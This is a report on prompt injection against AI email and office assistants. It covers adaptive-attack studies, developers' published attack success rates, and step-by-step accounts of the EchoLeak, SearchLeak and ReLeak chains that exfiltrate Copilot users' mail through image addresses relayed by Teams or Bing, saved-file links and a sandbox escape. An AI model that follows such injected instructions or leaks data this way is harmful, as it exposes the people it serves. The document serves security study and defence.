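In the second phase, from March to April 2025, the organisers updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge, and blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. Nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is the most encouraging result for an email assistant in any of these tests, but the phase lasted only five weeks and used only the first two of the four levels. The organisers also made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The user in the contest only wanted a summary or an answer, so any outgoing email was suspicious, and removing the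 email tool would have defeated every attack. An assistant that also answers email needs that tool, and its defences would have to distinguish replies the user wants from those the user doesn't.

Researchers now also use the collected emails to test defences. In earlier benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, but it made an unauthorised tool call in response to 32% of the contest's attacks. The emails were simply more varied than the short templates in those benchmarks, and nobody had adapted them to Meta SecAlign.

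### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried seriously to break 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In their original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study appeared at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, in 2026.

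Nasr and colleagues attacked defences using four methods. The first used gradients, which show how small changes in the text would affect the model's output, so it required access to the model's internals. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. The third was an automated search in which a language model proposed variants of an attack and software kept the best and prompted the model for more. The fourth was a contest for human attackers. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios and defences, and the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

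AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, while the automated search succeeded 96% of the time. The same search succeeded more than 90% of the time against the ProtectAI and PromptGuard filters, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. MELON, another defence, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway. The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without information about this method, and in 95% with it.

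One objection is that few real attackers have these advantages. When testing filters, for example, Nasr and colleagues gave the search each filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending emails wouldn't see. Their results show that these defences can be broken, which is what matters to someone guarding against a determined attacker, but not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need. Nasr and colleagues also tested only defences that work through the text or the model, and none that limit the agent's tools.

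Fixed tests are still common. *RAISED* (October 2026), which describes a training method, restricts its claims to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but it succeeded too rarely to learn anything. They sensibly refused to count this as evidence of robustness, since the attack may have failed only because its search was poor.

### An attacker who sees only success or failure

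*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a less privileged attacker, who doesn't know the defence, the model or the user's request. The attacker learns only how many times an injection has worked, for example by counting the payments that arrive. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the best attempts so far with their scores, analyses why some did better and writes a new one. Software then tries the new text on all the user tasks that involve reading the same document, and adds the text and its score to the list of attempts. After six rounds, it keeps the best new text.

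Ma and colleagues ran this attack against ten defences and five target models in three AgentDojo environments. They also ran it in three environments from a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, but with only nine of the defences and two of the models. They left out AgentDojo's office environment, which centres on email, because the agents had completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in about half of its cases. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini in the three AgentDojo environments.

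| Defence | What it does | User tasks completed, no attack | Cases where the fixed attack succeeded | Cases where the adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| Reminder | Puts a warning before each tool result | 68% | 39% | 40% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 60% | 52% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 63% | 54% | 49% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 44% | 0% | 28% |
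| ProtectAI | Filters text | 47% | 7% | 15% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 65% | 13% | 33% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls | 63% | 8% | 8% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE | Tracks where data came from | 60% | 6% | 4% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required a new text every time. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better.

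PIGuard's results show the problem with fixed tests most clearly. It stopped every fixed attack, so a developer who saw only those results would choose it, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28% of cases. In one of them, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The fixed injection was addressed to the assistant, and PIGuard deleted nearly all of it. The adaptive version looked like part of the invoice, gave the attacker's account as the place to pay, and contained no sentence that read as a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid. A human clerk might well have done the same. Checking the account against a list of known payees would have prevented the payment, but a better filter for commands would not.

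PIGuard did better on the other models. The adaptive attack succeeded in 10.5% of cases with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, about 5% with GPT-5.4-mini and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had resisted nearly every attack without any defence, so little of that last result is due to PIGuard. PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70% to 47%, because the filter also deletes harmless text that the agent needs.

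When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28% to 23%. The model changed its texts mainly to get past the filter, and they stopped working on the agent. Some emails in LLMail-Inject similarly escaped detection but achieved nothing. More rounds helped the attacker a little, raising its success rate to 31% after twelve.

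The defences that best resisted attacks don't depend on recognising hostile text. Across the five models, the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent in at most 8% of cases, and Progent reduced task completion by 3 to 11 percentage points. DRIFT kept the attack success rate at 9% or below, but usually reduced task completion much more, such as by 25 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most secure and reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE balanced security and task completion better, but four people worked on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

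### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves to the content that the agent reads:

- In a fully specified task, the user names the action and all its details, for example by giving the new address to put on an account. Questions that only require reading and calculation also count.
- In a parameter-open task, the user names the action but the agent must find some of the details, as when it pays a bill whose amount and payee are in a file.
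- In an action-open task, the content determines the action itself. The user might ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page.

With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17% of fully specified cases, 31% of parameter-open cases and 54% of action-open cases. The last figure is a revision, down from the 64% that the abstract of the June version of *AutoDojo* (2026) gave for action-open tasks under a filter. Both figures are shaky, because the revised one comes from 24 cases built on only four user tasks. In the AgentDyn environments, which supply 114 more action-open cases, the rates with the same model and filter were lower but rose in the same order, at 6%, 16% and 26%.

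This order doesn't always hold. In AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence was more vulnerable on parameter-open tasks than on action-open ones. In the benchmark's daily-life environment, the kind of task made little difference, apparently because the agent read much the same material whatever the user asked.

Apart from these percentages, there is good reason to expect action-open tasks to be the hardest to protect. Most defences assume that instructions in outside content are unwanted, but a user who says "do what this email asks" wants the agent to follow them. A marker telling the model to ignore instructions in the email contradicts the user's request, and a filter that deletes them leaves the agent with nothing to do. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and whether the user would agree to it, and the wording may not show either.

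Limiting an agent's tools has the same problem. On many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT gave the agent only tools for reading, because the request didn't justify any others. This kept attacks on GPT-4o-mini from succeeding in more than 8% of AgentDojo's action-open cases. But an agent that can only read can't carry out the to-do list, so part of this security comes from not doing the task. The protection is also incomplete, since the adaptive attack succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases when Progent was used with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

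Requests that leave the action open are common in email work. In at least half of AgentDyn's twelve action-open tasks, the user tells the agent to do what somebody has asked for in an email. A user who asks an assistant to answer the inbox overnight leaves the action open for every message.

### Why simple tasks flatter defences

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) argued that AgentDojo also makes defences look more useful than they are. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. In the rest, a defence can make the agent plan every step in advance and refuse to deviate, and the agent can still complete the task. AgentDojo's documents also contain hardly any helpful instructions, so a defence can delete every instruction it finds without disrupting the task. On a real website, most instructions are harmless, such as telling a customer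 to log in before paying.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks about shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and to follow at least one outside instruction. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. They also put injections in more realistic places, such as an advertisement on a web page instead of text written by the page's honest owner.

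The defences made GPT-4o much less useful. With no defence and no attack, it completed 53% of the tasks. It completed 30% with DRIFT, 10% with PIGuard, 8% with the tool filter, 7% with Progent, and none with ProtectAI or CaMeL. The tool filter often withheld tools that turned out to be necessary later, and Progent increasingly blocked useful tools as the tasks went on.

Meta SecAlign kept its usefulness, completing 55% of the tasks, and the fixed attack succeeded in 9% of cases. Li and colleagues consider it a much more realistic candidate for deployment. That seems too generous, because AgentDyn used a fixed attack, and Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of their attacks on the same model. AgentDyn's measurements of lost usefulness are much stronger evidence than its attack success rates, because they don't depend on how good the attacker is.

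Two features of the test may exaggerate the losses. First, Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. A product could let the user approve an unexpected step, though this would interrupt them. Second, CaMeL needs security rules written for each environment, and Ma and colleagues declined to test it on AgentDyn because of this. Still, they found the same sharp drop for Progent with GPT-4o-mini, from 47% of tasks completed to 7%, while the fixed attack still succeeded in 15% of cases. Progent's good result on AgentDojo evidently depended on short, predictable tasks. With the same model, ROPE reduced task completion by only about 3 percentage points, and attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of cases.

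### From simulations to current products

The most striking figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so 28% is not a reliable estimate for an email assistant on sale in December 2026. The adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8% of the AgentDojo cases, even without any defence. Ma and colleagues also tested one larger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with PIGuard in place. The fixed attack never worked, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 8% of cases.

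Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on the standard AgentDojo injection. If so, a score near zero mainly reflects that the model has seen the text before. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 19 models and 41,824 simulated attacks, and finds that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. Added instructions were the most effective single defence in those tests but did little in AutoDojo, so the ranking of defences can change with the test.

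Attackers also have better models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from November, describes teams of agents that search for injections together and share notes on what works. Fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, and human attackers were finding little by autumn 2026, but the agent teams still succeeded against models that had looked robust. They succeeded more often when they used a more capable attacking model. So an adaptive test from 2025 can't show that a defence would survive the attackers of late 2026.

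The attacker's goals in this study were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. Kurakin and colleagues chose them because a model that detects theft and refuses to send out a password may still follow other instructions in a stranger's text. An email assistant with that weakness would pass a test full of obvious crimes but might still accept a meeting or forward an innocuous-looking file on a stranger's instructions.

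Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models, so their results describe the models and not the products. A vendor can combine several defences, ask the user before sending anything, and block a new attack once someone reports it. Simulations with one model and one defence leave out all of these measures, along with much of what a product exposes to attack, including connectors the customer added recently and notes saved from an earlier session.

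## How often current models are hijacked, by their developers' measurements

Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. These tests cover newer and larger models than most academic studies do, and some include a product's safeguards. The figures go out of date quickly. The most detailed ones below date from July and September 2026, and by November *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was reviewing the card for a newer Anthropic model.

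### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives two main results. In the first test, GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, planted instructions in outside content. These attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so the test partly measures how well Astra resists a familiar kind of attacker.

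The second result uses 1,810 attacks from contests run by the security firm Gray Swan. The attacks were designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra in which OpenAI had switched on safeguards.

The two kinds of test can rank models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. When Anthropic ran a smaller set of Gray Swan's attacks on the same models, with 15 attempts, the success rates were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

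Models that share a brand can also differ a lot in how often attacks on them succeed. GPT-6 Sol let through 2.87% of indirect attacks, nearly 14 times Astra's rate, according to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

A model's average failure rate may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a particular setting. In another test in OpenAI's card, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where posts encouraged it to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose average failure rate was 3.77%, followed those instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra followed them in none. OpenAI treats this as a test of unwanted communication between agents, not of prompt injection, and it repeatedly revised the test to draw out bad behaviour. But, as in prompt injection, the instructions were in content the agent came across while working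 for someone else.

### Claude Opus 5 on the shared benchmark

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains the most detailed published figures. Some come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. Contestants looked for ways to hijack leading models in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic then selected 1,130 of their attacks that worked well on more than one model.

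Against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5.

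Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with the other rates, because OpenAI used a larger set that included attacks from a later contest. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on that set, at 27.0% compared with 20.0% on Anthropic's. If Astra's rate changed in the same proportion, it would be about 6% on Anthropic's set, three times the rate for Opus 5. This conversion is rough, but it is better than comparing OpenAI's 0.21% with Anthropic's 0.2%, which come from unrelated tests.

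Google has no directly comparable figure on this benchmark, because contestants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce the attacks, which puts it at a disadvantage. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports some successful attacks on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor believes that no other benchmark has achieved this.

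Anthropic warns in the same card, citing Nasr and colleagues, that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The warning applies to Anthropic's own figures of 0.2% and 2.0%, because contestants found the attacks used in those tests by working against older models in early 2026, and nobody revised the attacks to beat Opus 5.

### Browsers, code and screens

Anthropic therefore also tests against attackers who refine their attacks. The table shows its results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, both with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

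| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | None | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.7%; 11 of 129 |
| Browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Coding | 200 | None | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 200 | None | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 |
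| Controlling a computer's screen | 200 | Probes | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |

Before the model acts on a tool's output, probes flag anything in it that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

The browser result with auto mode is the best that any developer reports here, and a large improvement on the model without safeguards. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios (8.5%).

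A score of zero also has a margin of error. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic chose them rather than sampling at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic describes attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but doesn't say whether they could also practise against auto mode. In earlier cards, Anthropic reported a live contest in which people attacked the newest model directly, but the contest for Opus 5 wasn't ready at release.

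The zero was also measured in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that always has probes on, even without auto mode. A company that builds its own email assistant on Opus 5 and adds no safeguards gets something closer to the bare model.

ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as writing that a well-aligned model, probes and auto mode together bring attackers' success rate in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, down to "~0". That may be true, but the coding test in the card had only the probes switched on, and attackers still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios.

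A low attack success rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it reported the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, but in the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against the model succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, does slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the shared benchmark, at 5.9% within 15 attempts, but in the browser test without safeguards it has the lowest rate of any Claude model in the card, at 0.93%. Neither developer gives a separate rate for an assistant that reads and answers email, and these results are too uneven to infer one safely.

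### How the Claude figures have changed

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most resistant model in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack from an older Gray Swan benchmark got through its safeguards 4.7% of the time. The success rate was 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Rates for some competitors were as high as 92%.

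Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that when the model controlled a computer's screen without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. In Anthropic's more recent tests of the same kind, also without safeguards, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in half the scenarios for Opus 4.8 and in 1 of 14 for Opus 5.

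Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards, whereas Opus 4.8 was hijacked in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The higher rate for Opus 4.8 is more likely to reflect a harder test than a worse model. Anthropic has also retired one Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Developers replace tests that have become too easy for their models, so published rates can understate progress over time. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the most reliable part of the trend, because both models took the same tests.

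### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 5 on the shared benchmark, *p* is 0.2% and *n* is 15, which gives about 3%, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

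The same calculation overshoots in other tests too:

| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, shared benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shared benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others and successes cluster in them. The clearest case is Opus 5 controlling a screen without safeguards. Attackers succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), and all of those successes came from one scenario, where they succeeded in 7.5% of 200 attempts. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed.

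The average is therefore a poor guide for any particular user. An attacker would need about 128 attempts for an even chance of success at 0.54% per attempt, but only nine at 7.5%. A user whose assistant is in the weak situation is much less safe than the published rate implies, while a user in one of the other 13 may be safer, and neither can easily find out which situation they are in.

### One email to many assistants

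An attacker with no particular target can send the same email to many people. If the email reached 100,000 assistants, a success rate of 0.2% would mean about 200 were hijacked. At the 2.87% that Cross reports for GPT-6 Sol, about 2,900 would be.

These are averages over many different attacks. If an attacker emailed one text to 100,000 copies of the same model, most texts would probably hijack none of them, and a few might hijack thousands. That helps the attacker, who can subscribe to the same assistant, try a few hundred texts on a private mailbox, and send only the best. So 200 is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who picks a text at random from the benchmark, but one who tests them first should do better.

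Scale also helps vendors, because identical emails arriving in thousands of mailboxes are easier to notice than one tailored message. A vendor that spots them can block the text for everyone, but whether it does so before the first 200 mailboxes have leaked depends on how closely it watches.

### From a benchmark to a real mailbox

These rates are the share of attacks that succeeded, not the chance that the next email will hijack an assistant, because very few real emails are attacks. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts across test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

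The tests are harsher than ordinary use. Anthropic selects browser environments in which the model is certain to see the attack, whereas a real malicious email may go to the spam folder, or the user may never ask about it. The attackers can also optimise against the exact scenario, with up to 200 attempts. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually lack both that knowledge and that many attempts, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

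This argument is stronger for a company's private agent than for a popular email assistant, which anyone can buy and study. Failed attempts also lead to detection only if somebody looks for them. If an assistant works through unread mail overnight, a failed injection may leave no trace except a slightly odd email.

Other features make the tests too lenient. The shared benchmark counts only irreversible harms such as stolen data, deleted files and unwanted payments, so a false summary wouldn't affect a model's score. Real users also connect extra tools and make requests that let the agent choose what to do, such as "deal with my inbox". The real rate could be well above or well below 0.2%, and it will differ between mailboxes.

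### Whether a small remaining risk is acceptable

Those who think the risk is manageable, including OpenAI, compare agents to human employees, whom firms restrict but still allow to read email. On this view, an agent that resists 99.8% of attacks could reasonably be treated the same way.

They could add that agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. OpenAI tested Astra on deliberately confusing tasks in simulated office applications, including email. Every task had a safe solution. Under the default policy on when to ask for confirmation, 3.0% of runs ended in an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised message or payment. Those tests are harder than everyday work, so the figure can't be compared directly with an injection rate. Still, anyone who uses such an agent already accepts some errors, and needs limits and backups to contain them.

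Willison holds agents to the standard of web security, where stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade because attackers look for the ones that get through. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted in August, Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Eleven months later, Schneier (2026) acknowledged the improvement in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, but a lower rate of successful attacks does not guarantee security.

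Attacks also tend to do more harm than equally frequent accidents. A file that an agent sends to the wrong person by mistake usually reaches someone with no use for it, while a hijacked agent sends the file to an attacker who wants it.

Much of this dispute depends on the size of the worst loss. Suppose a shop's agent can grant refunds of up to $50 without asking anyone. If a mass attack fools it 200 times, the shop loses at most $10,000, which it can budget for and perhaps recover. OpenAI's comparison works well for this case, for misfiled newsletters, for drafts that a person reads carefully before sending, and for anything else that is easy to undo. But if the same attack empties 200 mailboxes, nobody can make their contents private again, and the attacker may use any password reset messages to get into other accounts.

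Even a low attack success rate can cause too many losses for a large vendor to call them rare accidents. An attack email that succeeds 0.2% of the time gives one user a 1 in 500 chance of harm, which that user might accept in return for hours saved each week. A firm with 100 such assistants would expect to lose a mailbox in about one mass mailing out of five. A vendor with 100,000 would expect about 200 losses from every mailing that got through.

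The low rates are least reassuring for someone an attacker has singled out, such as a lawyer handling a merger or a journalist with a confidential source. That attacker can study the assistant, imitate a real correspondent and keep trying for months. For these users, Willison's standard seems right whenever the assistant can both read the sensitive mail and send something out. The managed-risk view is more persuasive for a private user with an ordinary mailbox and a well-defended product, provided the assistant must ask before it sends, pays or deletes anything.

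## Demonstrated attacks on email and office assistants

The rates in system cards come from tests of a model. A finished product adds a search index, a page that displays answers, file storage and several filters, any of which can help or hinder an attacker. Outside researchers test the whole product. They build a working attack, report it to the vendor, and usually publish it once the vendor has fixed the fault.

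Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams, answers an employee's questions using the company's mail, calendars and files. Researchers have repeatedly attacked it successfully and described how. Three attacks published between June 2025 and December 2026, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, show step by step how data gets from the mailbox to the attacker.

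### EchoLeak: an email that nobody opened

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the material that the employee can open and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. That material includes email, so anyone who emails the employee can add passages to it. Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could steal data this way. Ravia (2025) gave the team's account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral point out in their case study, *EchoLeak*, that the attacker needed only one email and no login. Fortune (2025) called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

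The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifier for blocking injections. Aim Labs addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier failed to detect them. Text classifiers often missed injections in the LLMail-Inject contest too. The email also had to turn up in a search, so Aim Labs filled it with passages on common office topics. If an employee asked about one of those topics, the search would probably add the attacker's text to the prompt.

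Copilot then picked something sensitive from the rest of the prompt and put it into the web address of an image. Microsoft had two safeguards against this, and Willison (2025) explains how both failed. Copilot's software blocked links and images that pointed to unapproved sites, but the filter covered only the more common of the two ways to write a link in Copilot's formatting language. The page also had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The list included a Microsoft Teams domain, and one address on that domain would forward a request to any other site. The browser loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server.

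The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context. Aim Labs showed that it could leak internal memos, strategy documents and personal identifiers without any visible sign to the user or the administrators, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Aim Labs presented the technique as a new kind of flaw, an "LLM Scope Violation", in which an outsider's text makes the model use data that the outsider has no right to. Willison considered it another case of the lethal trifecta and saw no need for a new name. A vendor can hope to fix a new kind of flaw with one patch, but if Willison is right, more attacks of the same kind will get data out by other routes.

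### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began with a link instead of the text of an email. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a query in its URL. Copilot treated that query as an instruction, so an attacker could put instructions in the link. The victim had to click it once. Because the link led to a real Microsoft site, software that checks links for suspicious domains was unlikely to flag it.

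Here the attacker's words appeared in the part of the prompt reserved for the user's request. Even a model that never followed instructions in emails would have followed the attacker's query, because nothing in the prompt distinguished it from one the employee had typed. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside content doesn't help if the surrounding software presents that content as the user's.

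In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email in the address of an image. Microsoft's software wrapped Copilot's finished answer so that the browser would treat it as plain text and not load the image. But the browser displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so it had already requested the image by the time the software wrapped the text.

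That request still couldn't go straight to the attacker, because the content security policy blocked unknown sites. But the policy allowed Bing, which has a feature that fetches a picture from any address it receives and searches for similar ones. The browser contacted Bing, Bing's server contacted the attacker's server, and the attacker read the email's title in that server's log.

Even an email's title may contain a login code, and the inbox also holds password reset links. The Hacker News (2026) notes that a script could collect such codes and links during the few minutes they work and take over another account. The attack could reach mail, calendar entries, meeting notes and any indexed file the employee had permission to open. That includes files the employee has never looked for, such as a salary spreadsheet in a folder that somebody shared too widely.

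In its 4 June notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rates the flaw critical, lists it as not exploited, and says it has already fully mitigated the problem. The notice doesn't explain what Microsoft changed.

Varonis had used the same entry point before, in an attack on the consumer version of Copilot called Reprompt. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The technique then worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger guardrails. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported another Varonis attack chain, CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's persistent memory. Microsoft has also patched CoSnitch.

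### ReLeak: three ways out from one unread email

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the lab published three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). All three began like EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions sat unread in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the email. Microsoft's protections against injection stopped none of the three, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The attacks differed in how they got the data out.

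Another attack on Copilot also used Bing. Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's servers forwarded the data to an outside site. Unlike a SearchLeak victim, the employee didn't have to click anything.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The injected instructions made Copilot save a file containing a link with the stolen data in its address. Microsoft's systems contacted that address when they processed the new file in the background. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), reports that in Cato's tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Closing the chat would therefore not have stopped the leak.

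The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic enters or leaves this sandbox. Cato's researchers got around the restriction, and a program inside sent confidential data directly to an outside server. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, had reported in August that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs also broke out of Copilot's sandbox, using a single Word document to get into Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

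The table sets the five chains side by side. In each of them, Copilot worked with the victim's own permissions.

| Chain | Entry | Exit | Safeguard that failed at the exit | Fixed | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Unread email | Image address relayed through Teams | Link filter and list of allowed sites | By June 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
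| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | One click on a link | Image address relayed through Bing | Late clean-up of the answer, and list of allowed sites | By 4 June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Unread email | Image address relayed through Bing | List of allowed sites still let Bing act as a relay | 15 November 2026 | None, according to Cato |
| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Unread email | Link in a saved file | Background processing contacted the link | 11 November 2026 | None, according to Cato |
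| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Unread email | Program in the sandbox | Network isolation | 17 September 2026 | None, according to Cato |

### How an assistant without a send button sends data

None of these chains used a tool for sending email. Copilot could still communicate externally, because the model's output goes to other software that uses the network. A designer filling in a checklist of capabilities could have missed this after seeing no email tool on Copilot's question-and-answer page.

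Displaying an answer can send data out through an image's address. Saving a file can too, because other programs open the file later and may act on its contents. Running code can also send data out unless the sandbox is completely isolated. Whoever decides how a document service handles links probably isn't thinking about prompt injection. Following a link may be reasonable when an employee wrote the document, but it becomes dangerous once a stranger can decide what the link contains.

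Lists of allowed sites are also a weak defence, because they depend on data sent to Microsoft staying there. Teams and Bing would each contact an outside address on request. Varonis advises companies to treat any allowed site that fetches addresses supplied by users as a possible route for data to leave. This advice is sound but hard to follow at Microsoft's scale, because a search engine has to fetch content from the web.

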